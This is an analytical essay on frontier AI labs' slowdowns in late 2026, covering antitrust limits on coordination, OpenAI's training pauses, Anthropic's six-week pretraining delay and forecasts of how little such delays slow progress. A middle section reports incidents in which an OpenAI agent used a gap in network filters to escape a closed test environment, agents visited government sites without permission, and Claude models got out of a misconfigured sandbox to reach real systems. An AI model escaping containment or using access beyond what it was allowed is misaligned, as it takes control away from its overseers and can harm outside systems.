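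How much antitrust law hinders a slowdown depends on what the companies need from each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, they need a binding agreement, which the plaintiffs say the law forbids. In a trust dilemma, each company may only need to see the others slowing down. American antitrust law generally allows competitors to act alike if they haven't agreed to. Sharing information about training would still make restraint easier, but a cautious lawyer might advise the companies against sharing it.

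Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. In a policy statement that month, OpenAI also promised to develop standards with other labs "with or without government support". This suggests the law was not the main obstacle, at least for safety standards. Limits on speed are different because they are much closer to an agreement to sell customers less. Amodei wrote that some of the most useful forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

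That support looked unlikely in September. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, and President Trump rejected calls for regulation. Because an exemption would probably be refused, leaders could ask for one to look willing to slow down, with little risk of having to do so. But a leader who sincerely wanted to slow down would have needed to ask too.

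### A second pause, and a run of new models

OpenAI's controls failed again on 20 September. An agent assigned to look up information inside a closed test environment found a gap in the network filters and used it to reach a public chatbot. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that its staff received it three minutes later. The company had also found that its agents had visited government websites without permission. It stopped training and evaluating its most advanced models, and said it would not restart the run in which the agent escaped.

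OpenAI then held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk that the model would act without permission.

Anthropic had accidents too. The same Chinese report describes a review of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, which found three cases where Claude models had got out of a badly configured test environment and reached real systems. In response, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training. Both companies slowed down after accidents with their own systems, which is some evidence that the accidents changed how they judged the danger. But they may also have slowed down to reassure customers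 and regulators.

Google is a better test than OpenAI of what the new information would do by itself, because the Hugging Face breach was OpenAI's. Artificial Analysis noted that Google released four models in the seven weeks up to 18 November, the first about two and a half weeks after Hassabis had welcomed Amodei's proposal. If fear alone were enough to slow a company down, Google might have slowed down too.

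A company can release models quickly while training the next ones carefully, and Amodei's version of pacing doesn't require anyone to stop releasing products. Google had probably trained most of these models before September. But their release shows that publicly endorsing pacing didn't make Google less eager to compete for customers.

OpenAI's pause was also short. Its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, says the pause ended on 1 October. By 18 November, the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the model it had held back. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These rules make training safer without committing OpenAI to a slower pace, so a company in a prisoner's dilemma could adopt them as readily as one that wasn't.

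Meanwhile, the pace of research had probably increased. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, add that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself. A lab with no rivals would also use AI to speed up its work, so the acceleration isn't evidence of more intense racing. But it does mean a delay of a given length now gives up about twice as much progress as it once did.

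### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the decision.

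No incident had occurred, so this is the year's best evidence that a company will slow down because of what its leaders believe. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks would be half of a three-month gap.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's forecast that Anthropic's pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the forecasters think their model slightly understates the effect. That is between one and two hours for each day without pretraining. Most of Anthropic's progress continues because its other research does.

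The estimate also bears on how much Anthropic sacrificed. A company can lose customers by releasing a model late even if its research hardly slows, so Amodei and the forecasters may both be right. But a company that loses only a few days of progress toward more powerful AI hasn't given up much of its chance to build it first.

Some readers wondered whether Anthropic had given up anything by pausing pretraining. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be a serious deception and that an insider would expose it. Outsiders can't yet tell whether Anthropic gave anything up, but evaluators with an employee's access could.

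Anthropic also promised that when a new model advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept to its 14 days throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, AI able to do nearly all white-collar work would arrive about four weeks later.

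Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by about four months. The delay would be this short because researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is almost as good. Amodei had hoped in September that slowing down might gain a year or two.

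The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks this comparison was too generous and that slowing to 85 would have been closer. He supposes that Anthropic would need six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to only 12 weeks.

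The small size of these steps fits the incentive explanation fairly well. A company that wants restraint but fears falling behind would do a little alone and ask for a law requiring everyone to do more, which is what Anthropic did. The timing may have helped, because Democrats had just won control of Congress and calls for new restrictions were growing. A company can hope to influence a law by showing that it already follows a mild version of it.

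The steps also fit a cautious attempt to build trust. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to its safety problems. OpenAI's two known pauses add up to about 25 days, and its largest run was on hold for longer. If Anthropic slowed down because its closest rival had, it behaved like a player in a trust dilemma. But a company also loses less ground by slowing down when its rival is delayed, so one that cared only about its lead could have done the same.

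By 5 December it was too early to see whether rivals would match the delay.

### Why Anthropic won't stop

Amodei still rejects a complete pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Only the first reason would no longer apply if every country paused, so his remark in January may have overstated his interest in a pause. He seems to want everyone to slow down but not stop. Lifland, by contrast, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

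The commenter who compared the two companies' delays also defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it and a 60% chance if another company does. If Anthropic stays in the race and wins half the time, the overall chance is 70%, and leaving would lower it to 60%. The calculation leaves out the possibility that Anthropic's presence makes the other companies more reckless. If its presence lowers both chances by more than 10 percentage points, leaving would be better.

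Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety causes others to race towards superintelligence. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate, so doesn't think they make up for this. The case for Anthropic staying in the race depends on how much faster OpenAI and Google go because of it, which nobody has measured.

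A statement that the Center for AI Safety organised on 18 November goes further and calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the promise that Anthropic dropped in February. The signers include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, as well as safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster.

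Anthropic does warn about AI while racing to build it, but whether this is hypocrisy depends on which explanation of the race is right. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company can sincerely want everyone to stop and still race. If its rivals would have followed it in slowing down, however, Anthropic had a better option than racing and didn't try it until November, and then only on a small scale.

Anthropic had planned to start pretraining in November, so the delay doesn't seem to have been simply a reply to this criticism. The delay came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, so any loss in value from a further delay will show in its share price. Amodei says Anthropic will postpone the training again if it needs to. If it does so while its rivals keep releasing models and its shares fall, it will be harder to argue that the company slows down only when it has little to lose.
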